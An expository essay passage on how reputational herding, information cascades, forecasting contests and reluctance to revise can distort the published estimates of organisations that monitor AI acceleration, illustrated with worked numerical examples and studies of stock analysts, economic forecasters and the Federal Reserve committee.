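When several monitors publish similar figures for AI acceleration, their agreement may be much weaker confirmation than it seems. They may have used the same data, learned from each other's reports, or been afraid to stand apart. Economists call copying out of that fear reputational herding. It is the only one of the three causes in which a monitor's concern for its reputation distorts what it reports. Herding differs from the pull toward what everyone already expects, which affects even a monitor with no peers.

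### Agreement without herding

Suppose everyone expected 1.2, and monitors A and B each publish an estimate of 1.6. If each had separate evidence pointing to 2.0, and each piece was as precise as the prior, a reader should combine both pieces with the prior, which gives about 1.73. If A and B analysed the same data, or if B ignored its own evidence and copied A, the second estimate adds no evidence and the reader should stay at 1.6.

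Monitors of AI progress share a lot of data because much of it comes from a few laboratories. METR's October assessment relied on Anthropic's internal data, so any agreement between METR and Anthropic partly reflects a common source. If that data was misleading, both could honestly make the same mistake.

Learning from another monitor's report is also legitimate, and in the running example we can calculate how much B should learn from A. Suppose A has published 1.3, and B's own evidence would lead it to publish 1.6. If B trusts A, it can infer that A's evidence pointed to 1.4. Averaging the prior with both pieces of evidence gives 1.53, so an honest B should move about 0.07 toward A. If B publishes 1.4 instead, two thirds of that move has some other cause. Outsiders can't do this calculation because they don't know what B's evidence was.

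Monitors who sincerely try to learn from one another can still go wrong if they give only yes-or-no answers. Suppose people think it equally likely that AI acceleration has or hasn't reached a factor of 2, and each monitor has independent evidence that points the right way 65% of the time. The first two monitors say "yes". The third has evidence for "no", but two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so its best guess is also "yes". The fourth learns nothing from the third's answer, because the third would have said "yes" whatever its evidence. The fourth therefore also says "yes", even if its own evidence points to "no".

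From then on, everyone repeats the same answer, even though no one is trying to impress anyone. If monitors go by their own evidence when the evidence overall is evenly balanced, the group settles on the wrong answer about 22% of the time, however many monitors there are. A majority vote among 101 monitors who hadn't heard each other's answers would be wrong about one time in a thousand.

Economists call this an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of the research, explains that cascades depend on coarse reports. If the third monitor had published a probability, it would have been 65% with contrary evidence and 86% with supporting evidence, so the fourth could have told which evidence the third had. The survey also cites work by Greenberg (2009) on how unfounded claims spread through chains of citations in medical papers. An estimate of AI acceleration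 could spread the same way if each new report cited the last one and readers counted every citation as a separate finding.

### Why it is safer to be wrong together

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, gave the standard account of reputational herding. They argued that company managers could ignore substantial private information and mimic each other's investments. This wastes information that investors would want, but it can be rational for a manager who worries about their reputation in the job market.

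As in the model of a lone expert, nobody knows who is able, and evaluators judge each report once they learn the truth. But now there are two experts, and the second sees the first's report before making their own.

The crucial assumption is that able experts tend to see the same evidence, even when it is misleading. In *Reputational Herding*, her lecture slides on the model, Moreno de Barreda (2011) says that able people see "a piece of the same truth", while weak ones see unrelated noise. When two experts disagree, both therefore look less able, because two able experts would probably have agreed.

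Suppose two monitors have to say whether AI acceleration has reached a factor of 2, which people think is 50% likely. Each monitor has a 50% chance of being able. An able monitor's evidence is right 80% of the time, and two able monitors always see the same evidence. A weak monitor's evidence is no better than a coin toss. On average, a monitor's evidence is right 65% of the time, as before.

Monitor A reports "yes". The table shows the probability that evaluators will assign to monitor B being able once they know the truth, if they believe both monitors are honest.

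| | B agreed with A | B disagreed with A |
|---|---|---|
| **B was right** | 65% | 53% |
| **B was wrong** | 46% | 13% |

Agreeing with A helps B whether B is right or wrong, but it helps far more when B is wrong. Evaluators can excuse a mistake that B shared with A, since able monitors sometimes make the same mistake. They have much less reason to excuse B for being wrong when A was right.

Suppose B's evidence points to "no". It is as reliable as A's, so B should think "yes" and "no" equally likely. If B reports "no", its expected rating is the average of 53% and 13%, or 33%. If it reports "yes", its expected rating is about 56%. B can therefore expect to gain 22 points by hiding its evidence, even though it thinks A is as likely to be wrong as right.

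If evaluators realized that B always copies A, they would learn nothing from B's "yes" and would leave its rating at 50%. But B would still copy A if evaluators took a "no" to mean that B had contrary evidence, because saying "no" would reduce its expected rating to 33%.

In three cases out of eight, B has contrary evidence that the audience never sees. After two honest reports of "yes", the audience should put the chance that the factor has reached 2 at 74%. If B always copies, the audience should put it at only 65%, the same as if B had never reported. Copying could equally make the audience too calm, because B would copy a "no" for the same reason.

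### Copying when monitors have independent evidence

Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required able experts to make similar mistakes. If able monitors' errors are independent instead, B's rating depends only on whether B was right, rising to 62% if it was and falling to 29% if it wasn't. When B's evidence conflicts with A's, B expects a rating of 45% whatever it says, so it has no reason to copy A.

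Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that this conclusion depends on the exact probability people initially give to "yes". If it is 60%, A's "yes" and B's contrary evidence cancel out, leaving B at 60%. B then expects a rating of 48% if it says "yes" and 42% if it says "no", so it copies A even though their errors are independent.

If people initially think "yes" is only 40% likely, B would report the same contrary evidence honestly, because "no" is still the safer answer even after A's surprising "yes". In this example, the later monitor copies the earlier report only if that report confirmed what people expected.

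*Professional advice* extends this to a long line of experts who report in turn. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the experts' signals are independent, so an expert can't share blame with a colleague. Each expert faces the same problem as a lone expert, except that earlier reports have changed what everyone expects.

That change is enough to stop them from reporting their own evidence. In one example with two possible states, people start by putting the chance of "high" at 50%, and each expert has a 50% chance of having informative evidence. An initial report of "high" raises people's estimate to 62.5%. As an earlier section explained, an expert of this quality can be credible only when that estimate is between about 49.3% and 50.7%, so the next expert repeats "high" regardless of the evidence. More generally, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that if each informative report contains at least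 some minimum amount of information, only a finite number of experts will ever add any. The rest repeat what people already believe, and the group never becomes certain of the truth.

Like the limits on a lone expert, this result holds only if no single signal is very convincing. In another example by Ottaviani and Sørensen, some signals reveal the truth, and experts with independent evidence eventually learn it. But copying can return if able experts see the same signals. Copying is more likely when the earlier expert has a good reputation and able experts are only slightly better than weak ones, because the later expert then gains little by contradicting a respected colleague.

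Experts who know something about their own ability are also less inclined to copy. In the two-monitor example, B might have private grounds to think it is more likely to be able than evaluators believe. If able monitors see the same evidence, B would be willing to contradict A if it put its own chance of being able above 67%. If their errors are independent, the threshold falls to 55%. Willingness to disagree then becomes a sign of confidence, so some less able experts contradict their colleagues when they shouldn't, in order to appear confident.

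Ranking monitors against one another can remove the incentive to copy. Suppose A and B are competing for the same grant, so only the difference between their ratings matters to B. If B agrees with A, their ratings are equal. If B disagrees, it is equally likely to be right and finish 40 points ahead or to be wrong and finish 40 points behind. B therefore gains nothing on average by copying, as long as evaluators assume its reports are honest. Sharing the blame for a mistake doesn't help B beat A. With more competitors and one large prize, monitors may prefer to make forecasts that differ from their rivals'. Marinovic and colleagues find that forecasters become conservative when reputation matters more to them and exaggerate when competition does.

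### Boldness and careers

The theory implies that people whose reputations are still unsettled should have the most to lose by disagreeing with their peers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon tested this on analysts who forecast company earnings in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000). Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same.

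The comparison at equal accuracy matters most because an employer who cared only about errors would treat two equally accurate analysts alike, however far they were from the consensus. The extra risk for bold newcomers is consistent with employers punishing analysts more for being wrong alone than for being wrong along with others. But bold analysts might also tend to have other faults that employers dislike and accuracy doesn't measure, such as careless research.

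Analysts seem to behave accordingly. The 1998 draft of Hong, Kubik and Solomon's paper reported that older analysts strayed further from the consensus than younger ones and tended to publish earlier. Younger analysts who wait can see what others say before they commit. Survivorship could also produce some of this pattern, since bold analysts who lack talent may leave the profession early, and those who remain may be good.

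The direction of a bold forecast matters as well as its distance from the consensus. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make favourable career moves than equally accurate colleagues. When analysts covered shares that their own firm was helping to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. This looks like material interest, because optimistic forecasts help a firm sell shares.

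Macroeconomic forecasters also appear to grow bolder with age. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied the forecasts that economists gave to *Business Week*. As the economists became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. He took this as evidence that reputation influenced what they published.

The older forecasters' loss of accuracy is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply say what they think while younger ones conform. An honest forecast that makes good use of everyone's evidence should be more accurate than a copied one. But the difference can be tiny. Suppose a monitor in the running example knows the evidence of ten others. Its typical error is 0.115 if it adds its own evidence to theirs and 0.121 if it ignores its own. Copying therefore barely reduces the individual's accuracy, but the audience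 loses a piece of evidence each time. Lamont's older forecasters may have given their own evidence too much weight, or exaggerated it, while the younger ones stayed close to a consensus that was hard to improve on.

*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicts Lamont's results, using a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It attributes the conflict to a difference in how the two surveys work. Anonymity is a plausible explanation, since *Business Week* printed forecasters' names and the Philadelphia survey doesn't attach names to individual forecasts. If that is the reason, the conflict supports the view that reputation matters, though one pair of surveys can't establish it.

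Theory doesn't settle whether experience should make monitors more or less cautious. Suppose able monitors are right 80% of the time, weak ones are right half the time, and errors are independent. One mistake cuts a new monitor's rating from 50% to 29%, but an established monitor's only from 90% to 78%. This smaller loss could make the established monitor bolder, but it also has less to gain, because being right would raise its rating by only about 4 points, compared with nearly 12 for the newcomer. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* relies on this second effect and predicts that experts become more cautious as their reputation improves, because failures then reveal more about their ability than successes do.

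The analysts' records support the opposite prediction, perhaps because losing a job is all or nothing. A newcomer may be fired after one mistake, but a famous analyst only after several. Many organizations that monitor AI are young and depend on a few funders, which would put them closer to the newcomer's position. But no comparable record exists of which AI monitors lost funding after bold reports.

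### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Researchers can also look for conformity in committees, whose members hear each other speak before they decide. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, is an unusually good test because researchers can compare how members spoke when they expected privacy with how they spoke once they expected readers. In 1993 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, acknowledged to Congress that the staff had kept transcripts of the committee's meetings since 1976, which most members hadn't known. The Federal Reserve then agreed to publish the transcripts after a five-year delay.

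*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee became less willing to voice disagreement with Alan Greenspan's interest-rate proposals after the committee decided in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings. The herding model would predict this, because a member who objected and turned out to be wrong would now have a permanent record of being wrong alone. But other changes in the 1990s, including Greenspan's growing prestige, might also have discouraged dissent.

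Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to address this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to classify what members talked about, then compared how this changed among inexperienced and experienced members. Greenspan's prestige should have affected both groups, but the inexperienced members should have had a stronger wish to build a reputation.

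Hansen and his colleagues found evidence of more conformity among the newcomers, but also of better preparation. People who expect an audience have a reason to avoid raising an embarrassing objection, and also to read the data before the meeting. The researchers also measured how much members influenced the later discussion, and concluded that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

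Whether AI monitors would benefit from the same openness depends partly on how much their staff already prepare. A research group that examines evidence for eleven weeks may not prepare much more if its internal debates are published, and its members could still become less willing to disagree candidly. The committee also had a powerful chairman, whereas members of a group of equals might have nobody in particular to conform to.

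### The first warning and the rush after it

In Study 5, Caviola and colleagues found that people were much more willing to warn about an unlikely, large-scale risk if others had already done so. They attribute this to blame, since someone who joins others in warning won't be the only one to look foolish if nothing happens.

Study 6 simulated people who differ in how likely they think a risk is, or in how much they mind being blamed. Someone who is unusually worried, or who minds blame much less than most, warns alone. That makes warning safer for the next person, whose warning makes it safer for another, which can lead to a cascade.

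The earlier blame model, with 1 unit of blame for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose monitors who warn together split the blame for a false alarm equally, while each monitor who stays silent still bears the full blame for a miss.

| Warnings already made | Lowest probability at which the next monitor will warn |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 7.7% |
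| 6 | 3.4% |

Now suppose there are seven monitors. One thinks the event is 21% likely, another thinks 12%, and the other five think 8%. The most worried monitor warns, which is enough for the monitor at 12% to warn too. After two warnings, the five at 8% are willing to join them. All seven warn, although none has changed its estimate.

If the most worried monitor had thought the event 19% likely instead of 21%, none of the seven monitors would have warned the public, rather than all of them. Their average estimate would have fallen only from 10.4% to 10.1%. People would have been badly misled if they took the lack of warnings as reassurance, or if they thought seven warnings meant that seven monitors had each discovered something new.

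Later warnings also contain less information. The first warning shows that its author thinks the event at least 20% likely, while the seventh shows only that its author puts the chance above 3.4%. The later warnings can still be justified. If a precaution costs a hundredth as much as the harm it would prevent, society's threshold is 1%. All seven monitors put the chance above that from the start, so in this example the rush of warnings corrects their earlier silence.

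The rush would be harmful if society's threshold for warning were higher than the monitors' own. If the precaution cost a fifth as much as the harm, none of the five monitors who put the risk at 8% should have warned, but each would do so once two others had. Real monitors also learn from each other's warnings, so part of any rush may come from people who have sincerely become more worried, and the timing of the warnings alone can't show how large that part is.

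### What a joint letter reveals

Joint statements make it less dangerous to speak first, because organizers can collect names in private and publish them together. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) studies a formal version of this, in which supporters' names become public only once there are enough of them to protect each other, so opponents can't single out whoever speaks first.

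The paper cites experiments by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), in which people were less willing to express controversial views under their own names. Their willingness to have their votes revealed also depended on how many others agreed with them. An opinion can therefore be common long before anyone expresses it publicly, and many people can put their names to it without having recently changed their minds.

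This makes it hard to infer motives from a letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026. Some people might sign such a letter because they had independently reached the same view, others because they had read the same evidence or because a colleague's signature had persuaded them. Others might have held the view for years but waited to state it publicly until they could do so with other people. The list of names would not show how many people had signed for each reason.

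A missing name is just as ambiguous, because a monitor who doesn't sign a letter might agree with its main claim but dislike one sentence, or work for an employer that forbids staff to sign. People can only sign or not sign, so someone who thinks a danger is 5% likely may appear beside someone who thinks it is 80% likely.

We can learn more from what signatories had published earlier under their own names. A researcher who had made the same claim alone a year before wasn't waiting for others to make it safe. Someone who had said nothing in public might have signed because of new evidence, because others persuaded them, or because it felt safer to speak as part of a group. A private estimate recorded before the letter circulated would help to show whether they had changed their mind or become more willing to speak.

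## When reputation rewards exaggeration

Fear of blame and of standing alone keeps a monitor's figure close to what other people expect or have already published. But some rewards go only to those who disagreed with the majority and turned out to be right, and a monitor that wants such a reward has a reason to exaggerate.

### A contest with one prize

Ottaviani and Sørensen study this incentive in a contest where many forecasters publish at the same time and whoever comes closest to the truth wins. In one real example, *The Wall Street Journal* surveyed forecasters twice a year and typically wrote about the one who had been most accurate over the previous six months. Most people find it easier to remember who came first than to compare the size of everyone's errors.

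Contestants who tie share the prize, so each wants to be right when few others are. A contestant's expected prize is the probability that their number is right, divided by how many rivals would also have chosen that number if it were right. The probability is highest at the honest estimate and drops very little for numbers close to it. The number of rivals falls steadily as the truth moves away from the prior, because every rival gives some weight to the prior. Contestants can therefore raise their expected prize by choosing a number slightly further from the prior than their honest estimate.

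In the running example, the prior is 1.2 and the monitor's honest report is 1.6. Suppose all its rivals report honestly. If the monitor publishes 1.7 instead, it is 6% less likely to be exactly right, but it would share the prize with 25% fewer rivals if it were, so its expected prize rises by 24%. Its best choice is to publish its raw evidence, 2.0. Compared with the honest report, that makes it 63% less likely to be exactly right, but it would share the prize with 78% fewer rivals.

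The rivals can work this out too. Once they also spread out, the area around 1.2 is less crowded and there is less to gain by leaving it. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that there is exactly one linear rule that no contestant wants to abandon when all the others follow it. Each publishes Cs + (1 − C)m, where

C = (√(t² + 4vt) − t)/(2v)

This weight on the contestant's own signal is always larger than the honest weight, t/(t+v), but less than 1. In the running example it is 0.618 instead of 0.5, so the monitor publishes 1.69. The table shows how the report changes with the quality of the evidence.

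| Standard deviation of the evidence | Shaded report | Honest report | Contest report | Extra distance from 1.2 in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.71 | 1.84 | 1.86 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 95% |

Contestants with poor evidence exaggerate most. If their evidence is worthless, their forecasts are spread as widely as the possible true values. Laster, Bennett and Geoum found the same spread in 1999 for a large contest in which everyone has identical information.

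Contests reward bold dismissals of AI progress just as much as bold alarms about it. If everyone expected a factor of 2.0 and the evidence pointed to 1.2, a contestant would exaggerate downward, publishing 1.51 instead of the honest estimate of 1.6.

The audience loses surprisingly little accuracy. After evidence for 2.0, the contest report's expected squared error is 11% larger than the honest report's, while the shaded report's is 50% larger. A reader who knows the rule can also infer the monitor's evidence from the contest report.

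Readers who average several reports are better off with contestants than with honest monitors. Marinovic and colleagues point out that every honest report includes the same prior, so an average of honest reports gives the prior too much weight. If the true factor is 2.0, the reports of a large group will average 1.6 if the monitors are honest and 1.69 if they are contestants. In the running example, averaging the reports of just two contestants gives a smaller expected squared error than averaging those of two honest monitors.

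These results assume a large crowd of contestants, but only a few organizations monitor AI acceleration. With two contestants, the incentive can reverse. Suppose monitor A has published 1.3, and monitor B, after learning what it can from A's report, has a best estimate of 1.53. If B only needs to come closer to the truth than A, it should publish 1.31. That wins whenever the truth is above 1.305, which B thinks is 84% likely, whereas 1.53 has only a 69% chance of winning. An outsider would probably think B was copying A out of timidity. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit Steele and Zidek (1980) with the first study of this kind of sequential contest, in which the second guesser has a clear advantage.

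### Boldness as a sign of talent

Even without a contest, a monitor may exaggerate if it knows how good its evidence is and its evaluators don't. Trueman (1994) was the first to analyse forecasters who know more about their own talent than their evaluators do.

Suppose half of all monitors have good evidence, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half have poor evidence, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Each monitor knows which kind it has and reports honestly. Monitors with good evidence give it a weight of four fifths, and those with poor evidence give it a weight of one fifth, so the good monitors' reports are typically twice as far from 1.2. An evaluator who doesn't yet know the truth should put the chance that a monitor is good at 36% if it reports 1.3 and at 97% if it reports 1.8.

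When reputation rewards exaggeration, poor monitors have a reason to publish bolder figures than they believe, and good monitors have to be bolder still to distinguish themselves. Prendergast and Stole (1996) isolated this incentive in a model of managers whose evaluators see only their decisions and never learn the truth.

Evaluators who do learn the truth restrain this exaggeration, because a wild figure usually turns out to be wrong. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that experts who want to seem accurate will shade their reports toward the prior if they don't know their own ability, and exaggerate if they know it well enough. According to Marinovic and colleagues, what experts do also depends on how sure people already are of the answer. When people are fairly sure, an expert who gives a distant figure is making a striking claim to have better evidence. Such a figure impresses few people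 when nobody has much idea of the answer, so the pull toward the prior is stronger.

Zitzewitz, in *Essays in organizational economics* (2001), suggests that evaluators don't simply see through the exaggeration because clients learn how far an analyst's opinions are from the consensus more quickly than they learn whether the analyst is exaggerating. In the running example, a reader can see the contestant's distance from the consensus on the day of publication. But to have an even chance of detecting the exaggeration with a standard statistical test, the reader would need about 70 independent forecasts and the true value for each.

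Zitzewitz's model predicts more exaggeration from analysts whose clients underrate them, who forecast especially noisy outcomes, or who expect to make fewer forecasts in future. He found that analysts' forecasts of company earnings were consistent with all three predictions. Monitors of AI acceleration seem to meet at least the last two conditions.

### Telling exaggeration from shading

Theory predicts shading under some conditions and exaggeration under others, so we need data to tell which is more common. The usual test is whether a monitor's reports correlate with its errors, where an error is the report minus the truth. An honest monitor's errors average zero whatever it reports, so the correlation is zero. If a monitor shades, its high reports tend to be too low and its low reports too high, so the correlation is negative. If it exaggerates, the reverse is true and the correlation is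 positive.

| Running example | Average error after evidence for 2.0 | Correlation between report and error | How often the report is too far from 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded | −0.20 | −0.45 | 35% |
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Contest | +0.09 | +0.23 | 57% |

The last column corresponds to a simpler version of the test in *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006). The test calculates the share of forecasts above the consensus that proved too high and the share of forecasts below it that proved too low. The average of the two shares should be one half if analysts are honest, lower if they herd and higher if they exaggerate.

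Averaging the two shares addresses an objection to earlier work. Keane and Runkle pointed out that forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If a recession surprises forty economists, their forty errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty, and a test that treats them as independent will show patterns that could be due to chance. In the test by Bernhardt and colleagues, an unexpected fall in a whole industry's earnings makes more of the high forecasts too high but fewer of the low forecasts too low, so the two effects roughly cancel in the average.

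Bernhardt and colleagues found that stock analysts exaggerate, issuing forecasts that overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Zitzewitz used a different method and found that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. An analyst whose evidence justified a forecast 10 cents above the consensus would publish one about 24 cents above it. The contest formula gives a factor that large only if an analyst's own evidence is about two and a half times as noisy as the prior, which is plausible for people who mostly read the same company accounts.

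Studies of analysts' buy and sell recommendations are less clear. Marinovic and colleagues cite Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), who found that share prices react more strongly to recommendations further from the consensus. Investors would react this way if they believed analysts usually herd, and so depart from the consensus only when they have strong evidence.

### Economic forecasters, noise and overconfidence

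Forecasts of the whole economy are a closer parallel to AI monitoring, because many people estimate one number from mostly public data. Marinovic and colleagues fitted a model in which forecasters care about their reputation and about winning a contest. Forecasters in the model are honest at one particular balance of the two motives. Using 1,318 forecasts of American growth that *Business Week* published for the years 1972 to 2004, they estimated that forecasters gave their own evidence a weight of 0.27. By the same estimates, an honest forecaster would have given it 0.13 and one who cared only about winning would have given it 0.32, so the actual forecasters were closer to the second.

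Keane and Runkle's objection applies to this estimate. Marinovic and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that the estimate's statistical significance depends on treating the observations as independent. The 1,318 forecasts cover only 33 years, with about 40 forecasts in each. If forecasters' errors in the same year had a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts would contain only as much information about the average error as 64 independent ones.

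Anonymous forecasts are also evidence against the contest explanation. Forecasters who exaggerate to become famous should stop when their names won't be published. But Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters were even more spread out than those in *Business Week*. One possible reason they mention is that forecasters often seem to send the survey the same numbers they have prepared for publication.

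*Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) lists the findings of 20 studies of economic and business forecasters. Ten found some form of exaggeration, seven found herding, two found both and one found neither. The slight lead for exaggeration is weaker evidence than it seems, because eight of the ten studies that found exaggeration share an author. The studies also define herding in different ways.

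Clements objects, more seriously, that noise can look like exaggeration. By noise he means differences between forecasts that don't make them more accurate, such as those caused by a preference for a particular model or a fixed belief about long-run growth. A forecast that is high because of noise will usually prove too high. In the running example, an honest monitor whose published figures contained random slips of about 0.15 would show nearly the same correlation between report and error as a contestant.

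Noise can also look like herding. A forecaster whose figure was too high last quarter because of noise will probably publish a lower one this quarter, and so appear to move toward the consensus. If noise is the main reason forecasters differ, one test should show exaggeration and another herding in the same data.

Clements found this pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. On the test based on forecast errors, about half of the inflation forecasters and a third of the growth forecasters seemed to exaggerate. On a test based on how people revise their forecasts, about 60% of the inflation forecasters seemed to herd. A third test, which this kind of noise doesn't affect, rarely found exaggeration or herding. He concluded that the evidence for either in this survey was "far from compelling".

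Allayioti and Garratt reached a similar view in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, which studied exchange-rate forecasts for nine currencies up to 2024. On balance, their results suggested that forecasters exaggerated, but they attributed most of the differences between forecasters to noise and differing views.

Noise might explain part of the result for stock analysts too, since the test by Bernhardt and colleagues removes shared errors but not individual noise. It probably can't explain all of it, because to produce a factor of 2.4 without any exaggeration, noise would have to account for nearly 60% of the variance in how far analysts' forecasts were from the consensus.

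Overconfidence is harder to rule out. In the running example, a monitor that believed its evidence had a standard deviation of 0.315, when the real figure was 0.4, would sincerely publish 1.69. No test based only on reports and outcomes could distinguish that monitor from a contestant.

In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas try to separate strategic exaggeration from overconfidence by looking at how forecasters use public information. They find that individual forecasters revise their inflation forecasts too much, which both would predict. But the same forecasters overreact to some public information and underreact to other public information, which the leading strategic models don't predict. Broer and Kohlhas argue that forecasters overrate their own evidence compared with other people's, and so misread public figures that reflect what others know.

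The evidence that forecasts are overly bold is therefore fairly strong for stock analysts and weaker for economists. We don't know how much of the boldness is deliberate in either group. Someone reading a monitor's report can correct for exaggeration in the same way whether or not it is deliberate. But changing how evaluators reward monitors would do little to correct a sincerely overconfident monitor, unless the monitor also learned from the change how good its evidence was.

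### Famous for one prediction

Laster, Bennett and Geoum were writing about forecasters who depend on publicity. If employers value economists partly for accuracy and partly for the attention a winning forecast brings, those who depend most on attention have the most reason to depart from the consensus. One of the studies Clements lists, Ashiya (2009), did conclude that forecasters make extreme forecasts to generate publicity.

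Publicity also tends to reward poor forecasters. Denrell and Fang argued in 2010 that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may well be a poor forecaster overall. The running example shows how this can happen if we compare two monitors. A careful monitor has evidence with a standard deviation of 0.4 and combines it properly with the prior, while a reckless monitor has evidence with a standard deviation of 0.8 and publishes it without adjusting it for the prior. The table shows how often each would come within 0.2 of the truth.

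| | True factor is 1.2, as expected | True factor is 2.2, an extreme surprise | Typical error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful monitor | 68% | 7% | 0.28 |
| Reckless monitor | 20% | 20% | 0.80 |

The reckless monitor is much worse overall, but it is about three times as likely to predict the extreme surprise. Suppose evaluators think a monitor is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and the monitor then correctly predicts the extreme surprise, a factor of about 2.2. They should now be 75% sure that it is reckless. Journalists looking for someone who predicted the surprise would be more likely to find the reckless monitor, and would probably call it a visionary.

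This seems to contradict the idea that boldness is a sign of talent because the two arguments make different assumptions about why some monitors are bolder. Bold monitors are usually better if monitors differ mainly in the quality of their evidence and all use it sensibly, but usually worse if monitors differ mainly in how far they discount poor evidence. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for monitors of AI progress, so one spectacular success is weak evidence of skill without a record of the same monitor's ordinary predictions.

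### Which AI monitors are in a contest

People who publish AI predictions with specific dates have the most to gain from being the only ones who are right. Entrants in a forecasting tournament with many competitors and a large prize for first place face almost exactly the contest that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe. A tournament that rewards each entrant for their own accuracy doesn't create this incentive to exaggerate, even if it is called a contest.

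The AI Futures Project is in a less formal contest. If events closely followed a dated scenario such as *AI 2027*, its writers would be remembered for it, especially if few others had predicted the same thing. This gives them a motive to make bold predictions, but it isn't evidence that they exaggerated, since they may have published what they believed.

METR and the UK AI Security Institute seem less exposed to contest incentives. They mostly assess existing systems, and few rivals answer the same question at the same time. A government institute would probably lose more from a conspicuous mistake than it would gain from producing the most accurate estimate of AI acceleration. Laboratories reporting on their own models are not competing to be the most accurate either, and if they exaggerate, a commercial motive is the more obvious explanation.

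METR has some of the private knowledge that makes boldness useful as a signal. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR's researchers know better than their readers how strong their evidence was. In theory, this gives them a reason to move their figure further from what people expected, to show that they had seen something convincing. But readers know that METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, so METR has less need than an outsider making the same claim to prove that its evidence is good.

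Press attention can affect any of these monitors. A contest rewards only those who turn out to be right, which limits how much contestants will exaggerate, but journalists decide what to cover on the day a report comes out, when nobody can check it. If the size of AI acceleration is never settled, that attention may be the only reward a monitor ever gets for its estimate. A monitor that wanted only attention would choose whatever figure surprised people most, and if everyone expected rapid acceleration, that could well be a claim that AI was making no difference.

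## Changed assessments and warnings that cannot be checked

In the models discussed so far, each monitor publishes a single figure, and in most of them evaluators later learn the truth. Real monitors update their figures and choose when to speak, and what they publish can affect whether anyone finds out if they were right.

### Why monitors may move too little

Suppose a monitor published an estimate of 1.6 for AI acceleration last year, and new evidence has lowered its best estimate to 1.4. Evaluators can compare the two figures as soon as the second is published, without knowing the true value. A large change suggests that the monitor's earlier evidence was poor, because new evidence would have changed the estimate of a monitor with good evidence less.

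The mix of monitors from the last section shows how strong this inference can be. Half have good evidence, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half have poor evidence, with a standard deviation of 0.8. All report honestly, then see the same new evidence, with a standard deviation of 0.4. An evaluator who looks only at the size of a monitor's revision should put the chance that the monitor started with good evidence at 73% after a change of 0.05 and at 10% after a change of 0.2. A monitor whose honest revision is 0.2 therefore has a reason to publish a smaller one and leave the rest for later.

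Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager overreacts to new information, but later becomes too conservative and won't change the investments in response to it. A monitor that behaved this way would first publish a figure that was too bold and later defend it.

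Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, point out that studies by Lamont and by Hong and colleagues found the opposite pattern among real forecasters, who made more extreme predictions as they became established. But those studies measured how far forecasters' predictions were from their peers', and a forecaster can stay far from the consensus for decades without changing their mind.

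Changing a prediction can also be a sign of competence, as it is in a 2007 model by Li that Smirnov and Starkov mention. For example, suppose every monitor's first piece of evidence on a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time. A good monitor's second piece is right 90% of the time, while a weak monitor's is again right only 60% of the time. A weak monitor whose two pieces conflict has no reason to prefer the second, so it keeps its first answer. A good monitor follows the second piece, so it changes its answer 42% of the time. So if everyone reports honestly, only good monitors change their answers.

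Whether changing an assessment hurts a monitor's reputation depends on what evaluators think caused the change. They will tend to forgive a change that follows much better evidence, but have less reason to forgive one that follows a single new benchmark result.

### A test that doesn't require the truth

If a monitor expects to raise its estimate next month, it should raise it now. An honest monitor's past revisions therefore can't predict its future ones, and about half of its revisions should reverse the direction of the previous one.

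Suppose instead that a monitor always moves its published figure halfway from the last one to its honest estimate. If the honest estimate jumps from 1.2 to 1.6 and stays there, the monitor will publish 1.4, then 1.5, then 1.55. More generally, if it moves a fraction k of the way each time, the correlation between successive revisions will settle at 1 − k. A reader who knows that k is one half can recover the honest estimate by adding the latest change to the latest figure. (After the first revision, that is 1.4 plus 0.2.)

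Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran tests of this kind on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 adjustments that forecasters made between 1978 and 1982. They found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern consistent with an aversion to large, rapid changes.

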